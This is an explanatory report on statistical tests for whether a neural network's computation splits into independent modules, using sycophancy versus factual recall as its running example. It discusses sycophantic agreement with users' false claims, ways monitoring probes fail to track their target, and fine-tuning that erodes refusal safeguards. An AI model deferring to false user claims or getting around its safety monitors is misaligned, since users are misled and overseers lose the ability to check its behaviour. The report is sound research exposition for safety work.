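# Statistical tests for whether a neural network's computation splits into independent modules

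## What independent modules are and why safety claims depend on them

A neural network is modular to the extent that it contains parts that do their jobs largely independently of one another. Researchers can't tell this from the network's design, because nobody assigns jobs to the parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and researchers have to find out by experiment how the work is divided, if at all. Statistical tests of modularity are ways to run these experiments and judge how much of a result chance could explain. They matter for AI safety because many plans for making a language model safe assume that some unwanted behaviour depends on its own part of the network, which engineers could then remove, watch or protect.

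### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a function computed in layers. The input is a list of numbers, each layer turns one list into another, and the last layer gives the output. A language model's input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score for every token that might come next. Activations are the numbers the layers produce on a particular input. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer computes. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to a later one.

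Most current language models are transformers, which stack attention heads and neurons in a regular pattern. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the arithmetic for each layer in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. If h is the list of activations at one token, the layer first computes h′ = h + Attn(LN(h)) and then passes on h′ + MLP(LN(h′)). Attn stands for the attention heads, MLP for a block of neurons and LN for a rescaling step. Every block adds its output to a running total, but the blocks' effects on the final answer need not add up, because each later block takes in the whole total and transforms it nonlinearly.

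A layer with a thousand neurons produces a thousand activations, which together form a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A subspace is a set of directions in that space. A direction can correspond to one neuron or combine hundreds. Ablation means removing a part's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and measuring what changes.

### Three meanings of "modular"

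Modularity can refer to at least three properties, which are easily confused. Structural modularity means that the network's units form groups, with many or strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. Selective modularity means that each part serves one function, so ablating it impairs that function and spares the others. The usual standard of evidence for this is the double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs only function 1 and damage to part B impairs only function 2. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) takes this standard from neuroscience. Additive modularity means that changing two parts together has exactly the effect of changing one plus the effect of changing the other. Any difference between the joint effect and that sum is an interaction.

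A toy network with three units can have some of these properties without the others. Unit f has activation 1 when a stored fact contradicts the user's claim, and unit s has activation 1 when the user is insistent. Each is otherwise 0. No weight connects them. Both feed an output unit, which computes f − s and fires if the result is above one half. The model corrects the user when the output unit fires, which happens only when f = 1 and s = 0.

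The wiring is fully modular, with each unit carrying a single piece of information, but the effects of the two units do not add. Writing F(f, s) for the output, F(1,1) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(0,0) = 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, whereas additive effects would give zero. The effects interact because insistence makes a difference only when there is something to correct. Only one of the two ablations is selective. Setting s to zero makes the model correct every false claim, which removes deference and preserves the use of facts. With f set to zero, the model corrects nobody, insistent or not, so no deference is left to observe either.

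Suppose the two units instead carry f + s and f − s, and the network has two outputs: f, which is half the sum of the units, and s, which is half their difference. Each output is a sum of one term per unit, so the units' effects add exactly, but zeroing either unit damages both outputs. The two functions are still separate, but they lie along the diagonals of the plane rather than its axes, so ablating one diagonal would impair one function and spare the other.

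Saha and colleagues found something like this in trained networks. They trained small recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly over time, on eleven cognitive tasks and then tried to separate two of the tasks by ablation. In networks whose neurons used the smooth "tanh" function, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they assigned each neuron to one task and 0.47 when they searched for subspaces instead of sets of neurons. A network can therefore appear non-modular because of how the experimenter divided it into parts.

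Wiring is also a poor guide to function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. Each group had to recognise its own digit and learn roughly one bit about the other. They varied the fraction p of possible connections between the groups, which fixes the standard score for structural modularity at Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), with a maximum of 0.5 when no connections remain. Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections exists, the groups specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. The network is deliberately tiny, so the threshold will not carry over to a language model, but the example shows that sparse wiring does not imply separate functions. Strong connections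 between groups do not imply a shared function either, since two of them can cancel each other out.

Modules can also be defined at the level of individual weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that two computations can share neurons but use different weights, with the neurons only carrying signals. They therefore looked for the subset of weights that a network needs for a given task. In a network that could both add and multiply, the two tasks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. They treat specialisation as a matter of degree.

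The idea that modularity comes in degrees is older. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Simon used the example of a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with well-insulated walls between rooms and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out after some hours, but large differences between rooms remain. After some days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Whether parts count as independent therefore depends on the time span as well as on how much interaction is tolerated. This carries over loosely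 to networks, where two parts may look independent while a model answers one prompt and still affect each other over thousands of steps of further training.

### Safety claims that presuppose separability

One such claim is that developers can remove a harmful capability from a model and leave the useful ones intact. This requires strong selectivity, and the usual obstacle is that hazardous and harmless knowledge share weights. Unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights to erase chosen knowledge, then damage legitimate scientific knowledge along with the hazard. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "concept bleeding". In other cases, the knowledge only appears to be erased. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the best of nine unlearning methods lowered a model's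 score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge from 83.2% to 44.1%, but ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) raised it back to 78.3%.

Jin and colleagues instead create the separation that the model lacks. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many interchangeable blocks, or "experts". They added new experts, trained the model so that hazardous knowledge would collect in them, and then deleted them. The score after deletion was 32.4%, and the same fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts, however, and they had to remove it with a conventional unlearning step. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to start earlier, by confining a capability to designated weights during pretraining. Both projects suggest that engineers cannot count on a model already having a removable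 module.

Monitoring depends on a different claim, that one internal signal tracks one behaviour. The monitor is typically an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a larger model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, averages the results over the text and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold. Probes take little compute to run, and Google has deployed them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing designs trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, so the signal depended on more than the content it was meant to track.

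If the signal also carries something else, the monitor will follow the wrong thing as soon as the two diverge. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests lie-detection probes on cases designed to make them diverge. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe trained on examples in which truth and obedience conflict passed all three. The fault may therefore lie in the earlier probes' training data rather than in the models, and a probe's failure does not show that the network lacks a separate signal for truth.

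Developers also rely on a safeguard surviving changes made elsewhere in the model. If refusals depend on weights that the rest of the model also uses, a customer who fine-tunes it for a harmless purpose may disable them without noticing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests, which had almost never succeeded, did so in up to 85.7% of cases after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, whereas accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) documents the same kind of loss after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code. In Guo and colleagues' result, refusal failed while general ability mostly held, as one would expect if the two were partly separate. But a selective part can still be fragile, and for the safeguard to survive, it must be insulated from later training, which is the slow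 kind of influence in Simon's building.

### Sycophancy and factual recall

This report uses a recurring example, the claim that the part of a language model that produces sycophancy is separate from the part that recalls facts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, define sycophancy as "agreement with user premises or preferences despite contrary evidence". In a minimal example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer, and the model answers 5. They count this as sycophantic agreement only if the model answers 6 when asked without the user's opinion. Without this condition, a model that had lost the fact would look sycophantic, and a test of separation would record damage to recall as a change in sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that they could increase or decrease agreement and flattery separately, so "the part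 that produces sycophancy" may be several parts.

If the claim is true, developers could train or edit deference away without making the model more ignorant. Whether the evidence so far supports the claim depends on what "separate" means. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared the direction in activation space that marks sycophancy with directions that earlier work had linked to truthfulness, found limited overlap, and inferred "related but distinct mechanisms". Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads in twelve models and found that the heads most involved in sycophancy were largely the ones most involved in telling false statements from true ones, with a median overlap of 67%. These findings are compatible because one head can write in several directions.

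Pandey then set the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements went from 69% to 70%. This selective effect suggests the two abilities are separate, even though they share components. The result doesn't settle the example, because removing the heads increased sycophancy, which means they suppress deference rather than produce it, and because judging whether a statement is true is a different task from recalling a fact. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. By deleting weights, they could largely separate harmful output from other abilities, but they could not do the same for factual knowledge.

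### Chance and uncertainty

A null hypothesis is the default assumption that a researcher tries to contradict with data, usually that some effect is zero. For Pandey's two accuracy figures, 69% and 70%, the null hypothesis is that zeroing the heads leaves accuracy unchanged. A false positive is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. Researchers commonly set their threshold so that this happens in 5% of the cases where there is no effect. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists.

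Suppose accuracy before and after the ablation had been measured on separate samples of 200 statements each. If the ablation truly lowered accuracy from 69% to 64%, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the drop slightly less than 20% of the time. With 2,000 statements in each sample, it would detect the drop about 90% of the time.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range of values. With 200 statements per sample, the observed gain of one point has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +10 points, so the data would be compatible with no change and also with a substantial loss. If the statistical assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals produced by this method over many repetitions contain the true effect. This does not mean that 95% of future estimates will fall inside this particular interval. Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical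 tests* (2016) lists that misreading in its digest of *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a longer guide by Greenland, Senn and colleagues.

This matters especially for modularity because the claim is often that there was no effect, for example that recall was spared or that the interaction was zero. A small or noisy experiment will usually fail to reject such a null hypothesis even if it is false. To support a claim that recall survived, a researcher has to say beforehand how large a loss would matter, and then needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that large.

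## Turning a claim of modularity into a testable hypothesis

The claim "sycophancy is separate from factual recall" is too vague to test, because two researchers could run different experiments on the same model and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify what output to measure, which parts of the model to manipulate, what to replace them with, how their effects should combine if the parts are independent, whether to fix the split before seeing the data, and how much interaction to tolerate. Psychologists faced most of these problems decades ago when they tried to divide mental processes into parts, and their solutions apply to networks with some changes.

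### What to measure

The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines two parts of a process as modules if each can change without the other changing. To demonstrate this separate modifiability, an experimenter needs two manipulations, or factors. Factor F must influence part A but not part B, and factor G must influence B but not A.

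The experimenter can observe the parts only through measures of them. A pure measure reflects one part, and a composite measure reflects several. With a pure measure of each part, the experimenter has to show four things: F changes the measure of A, F does not change the measure of B, G changes the measure of B, and G does not change the measure of A. The first two are not enough on their own, since the measure of B might simply be insensitive. The third rules this out by showing that the measure of B can change.

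Sternberg's simplest example is an experiment by Seth Roberts on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Food became available a fixed time after a signal came on, and on trials without food the rats pressed faster and faster until about that time, then slowed down. Roberts took the time of the peak as a measure of an internal clock and the height of the peak as a measure of whatever controls the rate of pressing. Moving the food from 20 to 40 seconds shifted the peak by 20 ± 1 seconds and changed its height by −1.3 ± 2.5 presses a minute. Raising the probability of food from 0.2 to 0.8 added 42 ± 5 presses a minute and moved the peak by only 1.1 ± 1.0 seconds. (The figures after ± are standard errors.)

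Signal detection theory offers a comparable pair of measures for sycophancy and recall. Suppose a model agrees with a proportion H of a user's true assertions and a proportion A of the false ones. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Two candidate measures are discriminability, z(H) − z(A), for how well the model uses its facts, and bias, (z(H) + z(A))/2, for how readily it agrees. A model that agrees with 95% of true assertions and 40% of false ones has a discriminability of 1.9 and a bias of 0.7. If an ablation raises those rates to 98% and 60%, bias rises to 1.15 while discriminability falls only to 1.8. The model now agrees with many more false assertions, but its ability to distinguish them from true ones has hardly declined.

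The experiment also tests whether these measures are pure. Sternberg notes that researchers had long failed to find a measure of bias that stayed constant when they changed only the stimulus. Experiments with pigeons suggested that the problem was how researchers had been manipulating bias, and a different manipulation gave approximate separation.

Often the only available measure is a composite, which depends on more than one process. For example, when a user has asserted a wrong answer, the log-odds of the right answer against the user's answer (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) depend on both recall and deference. An experimenter can still use a composite measure to find modules, but only by hypothesizing how their contributions combine and testing all combinations of the two factors.

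Sternberg also distinguishes decomposing one process from comparing two tasks. Pandey's ablation, which raised sycophancy but left the model's ability to judge statements intact, compared two tasks. Inferring the parts of either task from such a result requires a theory of the steps in each task and which steps they share, and the comparison does not test that theory. The alternative is to use a single task, such as answering questions after the user has asserted a wrong answer, and vary how obscure the fact is and how insistent the user is. Obscurity should affect only recall, and insistence should affect only deference.

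### Which parts to manipulate

Obscurity and insistence are properties of the prompt. Varying them can provide evidence that the model's processing has separable parts, but not that those parts occupy different heads, neurons or directions. To test that, the experimenter has to intervene inside the network, and the result then depends on which of these units the experimenter intervenes on.

The earlier network whose two units carried a sum and a difference had this problem, and a numerical example shows how to repair the test. The inputs are x1 and x2, and the units are u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2. The outputs y1 = (u + v)/2 and y2 = (u − v)/2 equal the inputs, so the map from inputs to outputs separates completely. For inputs of 3 and 1, u is 4 and v is 2. Setting u to zero changes the outputs from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, while setting only v to zero changes them to 2 and 2.

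Rotating the axes by 45 degrees restores the separation. The new coordinates are p = (u + v)/√2, which equals √2·x1, and q = (v − u)/√2, which equals −√2·x2. Setting p to zero and leaving q alone gives outputs of 0 and 1, so this removes the first function without affecting the second.

A researcher who ablates whole attention heads and finds damage to both recall and deference has rejected a split by heads. The computation could still split along directions that cut across the heads, and researchers can learn a suitable rotation from data. Rotation is harmless in this example only because the network reads u and v linearly. If each unit passed on its value only when positive, inputs of 1 and 3 would give v = −2, which the network would replace with zero. No rotation of the remaining values could then recover both inputs.

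### What to put in their place

An ablation needs a replacement value, but zero or an average may be a value that the part never takes on real text. For example, a unit that is always either 0 or 1 may have an average of one half, which the later layers never normally receive from it. Taking the value from another prompt avoids this problem, but then the choice of prompt matters. To remove only the response to the user's opinion, a researcher could replace the activations of the supposed deference part with those from the same question asked without the opinion. For the recall part, the researcher could use activations from a question about a different fact.

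The distribution of prompts can determine the result. The toy network corrects the user only when a stored fact contradicts the claim (f = 1) and the user is not insistent (s = 0), so f and s interact. A four-point difference, which is the joint effect of two replacements minus their separate effects, shows this interaction only when the replacements change both f and s. Suppose the original and replacement values are drawn independently. If half the prompts contain a contradiction and half have an insistent user, a quarter of the comparisons show the interaction. If 99% contain a contradiction and half still have an insistent user, as might happen with a benchmark made up almost entirely of mistaken users, only about 1% of the comparisons show it. A researcher using that benchmark could easily conclude that the effects of f and s add.

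Balancing the prompts has a drawback when two properties normally occur together, because replacing each one independently creates combinations that never occur when the model is in use.

### How the effects should combine

Sternberg's best-known technique, the additive-factor method, applies to reaction times. If a person completes stage A and then stage B before responding, the reaction time is the sum of the two durations. If F affects only the duration of A and G only that of B, then

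RT(F, G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G),

and the effect of F is the same at every level of G. The equation also holds for averages over many trials, even if the two durations are correlated. Two factors that interact must, on this model, influence at least one stage in common.

Sternberg illustrates the method with an experiment by Andries Sanders and colleagues on sleep loss. Sixteen people saw one of the digits 2 to 5, either clear or degraded by extra dots, and responded aloud as fast as they could. In the easy condition they named the digit, and in the hard one they gave a different number according to a rule (for example, "three" for 2). They did this after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake.

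Sleep loss slowed responses by 17 milliseconds when the digit was clear and by 98 when it was degraded, a strong interaction. It did not change how much the unfamiliar rule slowed responses, since a model with purely additive effects of sleep and rule fitted the averages to within about 1 millisecond. The effects of degrading the digit and changing the rule were also close to additive. Sternberg concludes that identifying the digit and choosing the response are separate stages, and that sleep loss affects only the first. This surprised people who thought tiredness slowed all processing. The evidence is less precise than the fit suggests, because the raw data no longer existed and Sternberg had to estimate the standard errors from how far the averages deviated from an additive model.

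Durations naturally add, but other measures combine differently. In *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing*, a study of working memory, the probability of a correct response is the probability of activating the right set of items times the probability of then searching it correctly. A similar rule is plausible for a model facing a mistaken user. The model answers correctly if it recalls the fact and then does not defer to the user, so the probability of a correct answer is r × k, where r is the probability that it recalls the fact and k is the probability that it does not defer after recalling it.

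Suppose one manipulation lowers r from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing k, and another lowers k from 0.8 to 0.4 without changing r. The two modules are separate by construction. The table shows the probability of the right answer on three scales, with the interaction in the last column.

| Scale | Neither | Recall impaired | More deference | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
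| Log-odds | 0.94 | −0.08 | −0.58 | −1.15 | 0.45 |
| Log probability | −0.33 | −0.73 | −1.02 | −1.43 | 0.00 |

An additive test on either probabilities or log-odds would reject the separation. The effects add only when measured on the logarithm of the probability, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

In other cases log-odds are the right scale and probabilities are misleading. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and each of two manipulations adds 2. The log-odds are then 0 with neither manipulation, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, so the effects are additive. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The second manipulation appears to have much less effect when the first is present, but only because a probability cannot go above 1.

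Trying several scales and reporting whichever gives the smallest interaction is a weak test. It is better to have a reason for the scale, and in some of Sternberg's examples the reason comes from physics. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, discusses a word-recognition experiment by John Kounios that measured electrical potentials at the scalp. The combination rule is known in this case because potentials from different sources in the brain sum there. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after a word, two factors changed the potential by 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts, with an interaction of 0.01 ± 0.3. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, the same factors interacted substantially.

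The design of a transformer gives a weaker reason to prefer log-odds. The difference between its final scores for two tokens equals the log-odds of one against the other, and those scores are a linear function of the running total, apart from a final rescaling. The direct effects of two heads should therefore be nearly additive in log-odds, though their indirect effects may not be.

A multiplicative rule can also be tested against data. Sternberg describes an experiment in which F. C. Clark recorded how fast rats pressed a lever, at seven intervals since their last meal and three frequencies of reward. Going longer without food multiplied the rate by about the same factor at every frequency of reward. After Sternberg took logarithms, an additive model accounted for 99.89% of the variance in the average rates, and adding an interaction term accounted for only 0.02% more. In other animal experiments,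 the data required a hybrid rule, in which a third process adds its own responses to the product, so taking logarithms does not make the rule additive.

In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) bring the multiplicative case into machine learning. They call a function of two input features product-separable if it is the product of one factor that does not depend on the first feature and another that does not depend on the second. Equivalently, changing the first feature from one value to another must multiply the output by the same ratio, whatever the value of the second. In the table, impairing recall multiplies the probability by two thirds in both cases, from 0.72 to 0.48 and from 0.36 to 0.24. Their method applies a version of this check to the interaction between two features of a trained model, after separating it from the features' individual effects. The method can fail on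 a true product if the features are correlated.

Averaging over questions can produce an interaction even when the product rule holds exactly for each question, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. In a language model, r and k may well be correlated, since a model may defer most on the facts it knows least well. Suppose half the questions are easy, with r and k both equal to 1, and half are hard, with both equal to 0.5. One manipulation lowers r to 0.5 on the easy questions, another lowers k to 0.5 on the easy questions, and neither changes the hard ones. The average probability of a right answer is 0.625 with neither manipulation, 0.375 with either one alone, and 0.25 with both. These averages have an interaction of 0.11 on the logarithmic scale. Testing for the interaction within groups of similar questions before averaging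 avoids this problem.

### Fixing the split and the tolerance

There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 attention heads into two groups, and even more possible splits if arbitrary directions count as parts. The best split found in such a large search will look good partly by luck. To guard against this, a researcher can either choose the split in advance, perhaps from earlier work on the model, or search on one set of prompts and test the best split on another.

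Sternberg's method leaves room to search for better manipulations after a failed test. Each experiment assumes that the parts are separate, that the manipulations are selective, and that the measures or the combination rule are right, and a failed prediction may mean that any of these is wrong. Sternberg therefore holds that sufficiently precise data can demonstrate modularity but never its absence, since somebody may yet find a better manipulation. This asymmetry is troubling for a safety claim, because a developer can keep believing in a separate module after any number of failed tests unless the claim names the parts and manipulations on which it depends.

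Finally, the researcher must decide how large an interaction can be and still count as negligible. Sternberg's *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011) describes an experiment with six people in which one factor changed the timing of a brain signal by 121 milliseconds and the other by 2.5 ± 5.0. The 95% confidence interval for the second effect extends to 15 milliseconds, and the experiment would not have detected an effect smaller than about 13, so the small estimate does not show that the effect is negligible. The paper suggests basing the limit for a negligible effect on the sizes of effects that plausible models would generate. An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the interaction exceeds the limit, so the researcher has to show that it does not.

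With these choices made, one version of the recurring claim might read as follows. The model is given questions that it answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, but the user now asserts a particular wrong answer. Before collecting the data, the researcher has named two sets of heads, one for deference and one for recall. Replacing the activations of the deference heads with those from the same question without the opinion changes the log-odds of the right answer against the user's answer by at least 1. So does replacing the activations of the recall heads with those from a question about another fact. The effect of making both replacements together differs from the sum of their separate effects by less than 0.2, and the 90% confidence interval for this difference lies entirely between -0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to an equivalence test at the 5% level. The minimum of 1 rules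 out sets of heads whose effects add up only because replacing their activations does nothing.

The figures 1 and 0.2 are arbitrary, and a researcher would have to justify them. This version covers only additive effects. To claim that each set of heads serves a single function, the researcher would also need separate measures of recall and deference.

### Whether additive effects are evidence of modules

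Passing such a test may not be enough to show that the model has two modules. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages*, argue against the equivalent inference in psychology. They studied the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word that may itself name another colour. In an earlier experiment, paler ink and a conflicting word had each slowed people down, and the two effects had added. By Sternberg's method, this suggests separate stages. Stafford and Gurney combined an existing neural network model of the task with a standard model of decision making, and reported that a version with a single stage could also account for additive effects. In his own account of the work, *It isn’t simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (Idiolect, 2012), Stafford goes further and writes that both staged and single-stage systems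 could produce either additive or non-additive effects without any change of architecture.

Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replies that additivity supports the hypothesis of separate stages but was never meant to prove it. Sternberg also disputes the single-stage demonstration. In the simulation, a conflicting word delayed the response more than a neutral one did, by 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 (in arbitrary units) at five increasing strengths of colour. If the effects were additive, these five numbers would be equal. The simulation also required pale ink to slow word reading as much as colour recognition. Sternberg finds this implausible, because people gave similar results when the word was white and separate from the coloured patch.

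Several models without successive stages also predict additive average reaction times, but Sternberg replies that all of them do so through distinct processes that the factors influence selectively. These models therefore weaken the case for stages but not the case for separate processes. This part of the reply matters most for neural networks, because the claim that sycophancy and recall are separate doesn't require successive stages.

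Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, raises a more general objection, which Sternberg's reply to Stafford and Gurney does not address. Suppose a single module receives E = aF + bG, a weighted sum of the two factors, and a measure rises in proportion to E. The effects of F and G are then additive, even though there is only one module. If the measure instead follows an S-shaped curve as E increases, the effects interact. If the module's own response to E rises and then falls, F can even have opposite effects at different levels of G (a crossover interaction). No pattern in a single measure can therefore show that there are two modules unless the researcher assumes something about the shapes of these curves.

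The log-odds example is open to this objection. Two manipulations each added 2, but the four resulting numbers would be the same whether two modules contributed 2 each or one module received both inputs and summed them. Every neuron also starts by summing its inputs. One can reply that the two contributions were separate before the module combined them, and that additive modularity requires nothing more. That is a fair defence, but it means giving up the stronger claim that different machinery does the two jobs.

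Henson avoids this problem by taking at least two measures and assuming only that each one either always rises or always falls as the output of its module increases. Suppose a model's recall accuracy goes from 60% to 70% to 80% over two rounds of further training, while its agreement with false claims goes from 30% to 50% to 40%. If one underlying quantity drove both measures, the three versions of the model would rank in the same order on both, or in exactly opposite orders. They do neither, so at least two processes must be involved. Henson calls this pattern a reversed association. Ordinary significance tests suit it because it depends on effects being present, whereas a claim of additivity depends on an effect being absent.

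The pattern does not show where the processes are. Two brain regions with a reversed association may both be doing the same thing to inputs that earlier regions processed differently, so Henson concludes only that at least two modules exist in those regions or upstream of them. If the regions also send signals back, the modules may be anywhere in the network. Henson adds that brain scanners may miss the upstream activity. In a neural network, a researcher with access to the weights can record and intervene on every earlier layer.

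## Testing a split that has been proposed in advance

A researcher can check whether two proposed groups of parts have additive effects by running the network four times, once for each combination of two settings of the first group and two settings of the second. Tests of a proposed split combine many of these comparisons. The tests differ in what they treat as random, which determines whether their p-values are meaningful for a trained network.

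### The four-point difference

Let X stand for the values of the first group of parts, Y for the values of the second, and F(X, Y) for the output. With a second setting of each group, X′ and Y′, the four-point difference is

D = F(X, Y) − F(X′, Y) − F(X, Y′) + F(X′, Y′).

The first two terms give the effect of the first group when the second group is at Y. The last two subtract the same effect measured at Y′. D therefore measures how much one group's effect depends on the other's setting.

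The split is additive if F(X, Y) = A(X) + B(Y) for some functions A and B. In that case D is always zero, because each of A(X), A(X′), B(Y) and B(Y′) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the converse, suppose D is zero for every choice of settings. Fix one pair of reference settings, x₀ and y₀, and put them in place of X′ and Y′. Rearranging gives

F(X, Y) = F(X, y₀) + F(x₀, Y) − F(x₀, y₀).

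The first term depends only on X, the second depends only on Y, and the third is constant, so F is a sum of the required kind. The four-point difference is therefore zero everywhere if and only if the split is additive, however deep or nonlinear the network is.

In a trained network D will rarely be zero, and the useful quantity is the distance from additivity. Bogdanov and Wang (2020), in *Learning and Testing Variable Partitions*, connect this distance to the size of D. They were interested in control problems, such as steering two robots at once, which are easier to learn if the controls fall into nearly independent groups. Let δ be the smallest average error that any sum A(X) + B(Y) can achieve as an approximation to F, and let ‖D‖ be the average size of D when X, X′, Y and Y′ are independent random draws. The average can be the mean absolute value or the root mean square, provided it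 is the same for both. Then

δ ≤ ‖D‖ ≤ 4δ.

To prove the upper bound, we write F as the best sum plus a remainder of average size δ. The sum cancels in D, leaving four copies of the remainder, whose total has an average size of at most 4δ. The lower bound uses the formula with reference settings, which approximates F by a sum with an error of exactly D. Some pair of reference settings does at least as well as the average pair, so the best sum has an error of at most ‖D‖. For example, if the mean absolute four-point difference is 0.4, the best additive approximation has a mean absolute error between 0.1 and 0.4.

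With root-mean-square error, ‖D‖ is exactly 2δ. Subtracting the overall mean, the average effect of X and the average effect of Y from F leaves a remainder, r(X, Y), that averages to zero over X for every Y and over Y for every X. (Functional ANOVA extends this subtraction to any number of variables.) The subtracted terms cancel in D, so D² consists of four squared values of r and some cross-products. Each cross-product averages to zero. In r(X, Y) · r(X′, Y), for instance, the two factors are independent once Y is fixed, and each has mean zero. The mean of D² is therefore four times the mean of r². Bogdanov and Wang also prove that no other sum of a function of X and a function of Y has a smaller squared error than the sum of the subtracted terms, so the mean of r² is δ².

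Dividing by the variance of the output gives the cross-split share, the fraction of the variance that no sum of one-group functions can reproduce:

share = mean(D²) / (4 × variance of F).

It is 0 for an additive split. It reaches 1 when neither group has any effect on average and everything depends on the combination.

For example, let F = x₁x₂ + x₃, where each variable is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. For the split {1,2} | {3}, F is already the sum of a function of x₁ and x₂ and a function of x₃, so D is always zero. For the split {1} | {2,3}, the x₃ terms cancel and D = (x₁ − x₁′)(x₂ − x₂′). Each factor is zero half the time and ±2 otherwise, so D is ±4 in a quarter of cases and zero in the rest, and the mean of D² is 16/4 = 4. The squared error is a quarter of that, or 1. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the best additive approximation is x₃ and the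 remaining term, x₁x₂, always has a square of 1. The variance of F is 2, so the cross-split share is one half.

### Estimating the share in a network

A language model has other parts besides the two groups of attention heads named in a proposed split. Bogdanov and Wang allow for this by adding a third set of variables, Z, which stays the same in all four evaluations. In a language model, Z covers the prompt and every part outside the two groups. The test then checks whether F is a function of X and Z plus a function of Y and Z. Each group may interact with the rest of the network, as long as the two groups do not interact with each other.

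One way to estimate the share is as follows.

1. Choose a host prompt at random, and four donor prompts independently of it and of one another. Record the first group's activations on two of the donors (X and X′) and the second group's activations on the other two (Y and Y′).
2. Run the host prompt four times, once with each combination of these activations in place of the network's own, and record the output each time.
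3. Compute D, and also G = F(X, Y) − F(X′, Y′).
4. Repeat with new prompts, and divide the mean of D² by twice the mean of G².
5. Resample the sets of four runs with replacement, recompute the share, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a bootstrap confidence interval.

The variance is calculated from G, whose two terms are independent draws for the same host prompt. The mean of G² is therefore twice the variance that the two groups produce within a prompt. Using the variance across all prompts instead would make the share look small just because some questions are harder than others.

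For x₁x₂ + x₃ under the split {1} | {2,3}, 400 sets of four runs would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.61. The number of runs does not depend on how many heads each group contains. However, Bogdanov and Wang's guarantee requires a limit on how extreme the outputs can be. A modest sample can also entirely miss a large interaction that occurs on very few prompts.

The bootstrap in step 5 assumes that the sets of four are independent. If the same few prompts serve as donors in many sets, the researcher should resample prompts instead of sets, or the interval will be too narrow. If the output is noisy, such as a grader's score for a randomly sampled answer, noise with variance σ² in each run adds 4σ² to the mean of D², and a perfectly additive split appears to have an interaction. Measuring each of the four outputs twice gives two values of D with independent noise. The product of these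 values, averaged over the sets, estimates the mean of D² without the extra term.

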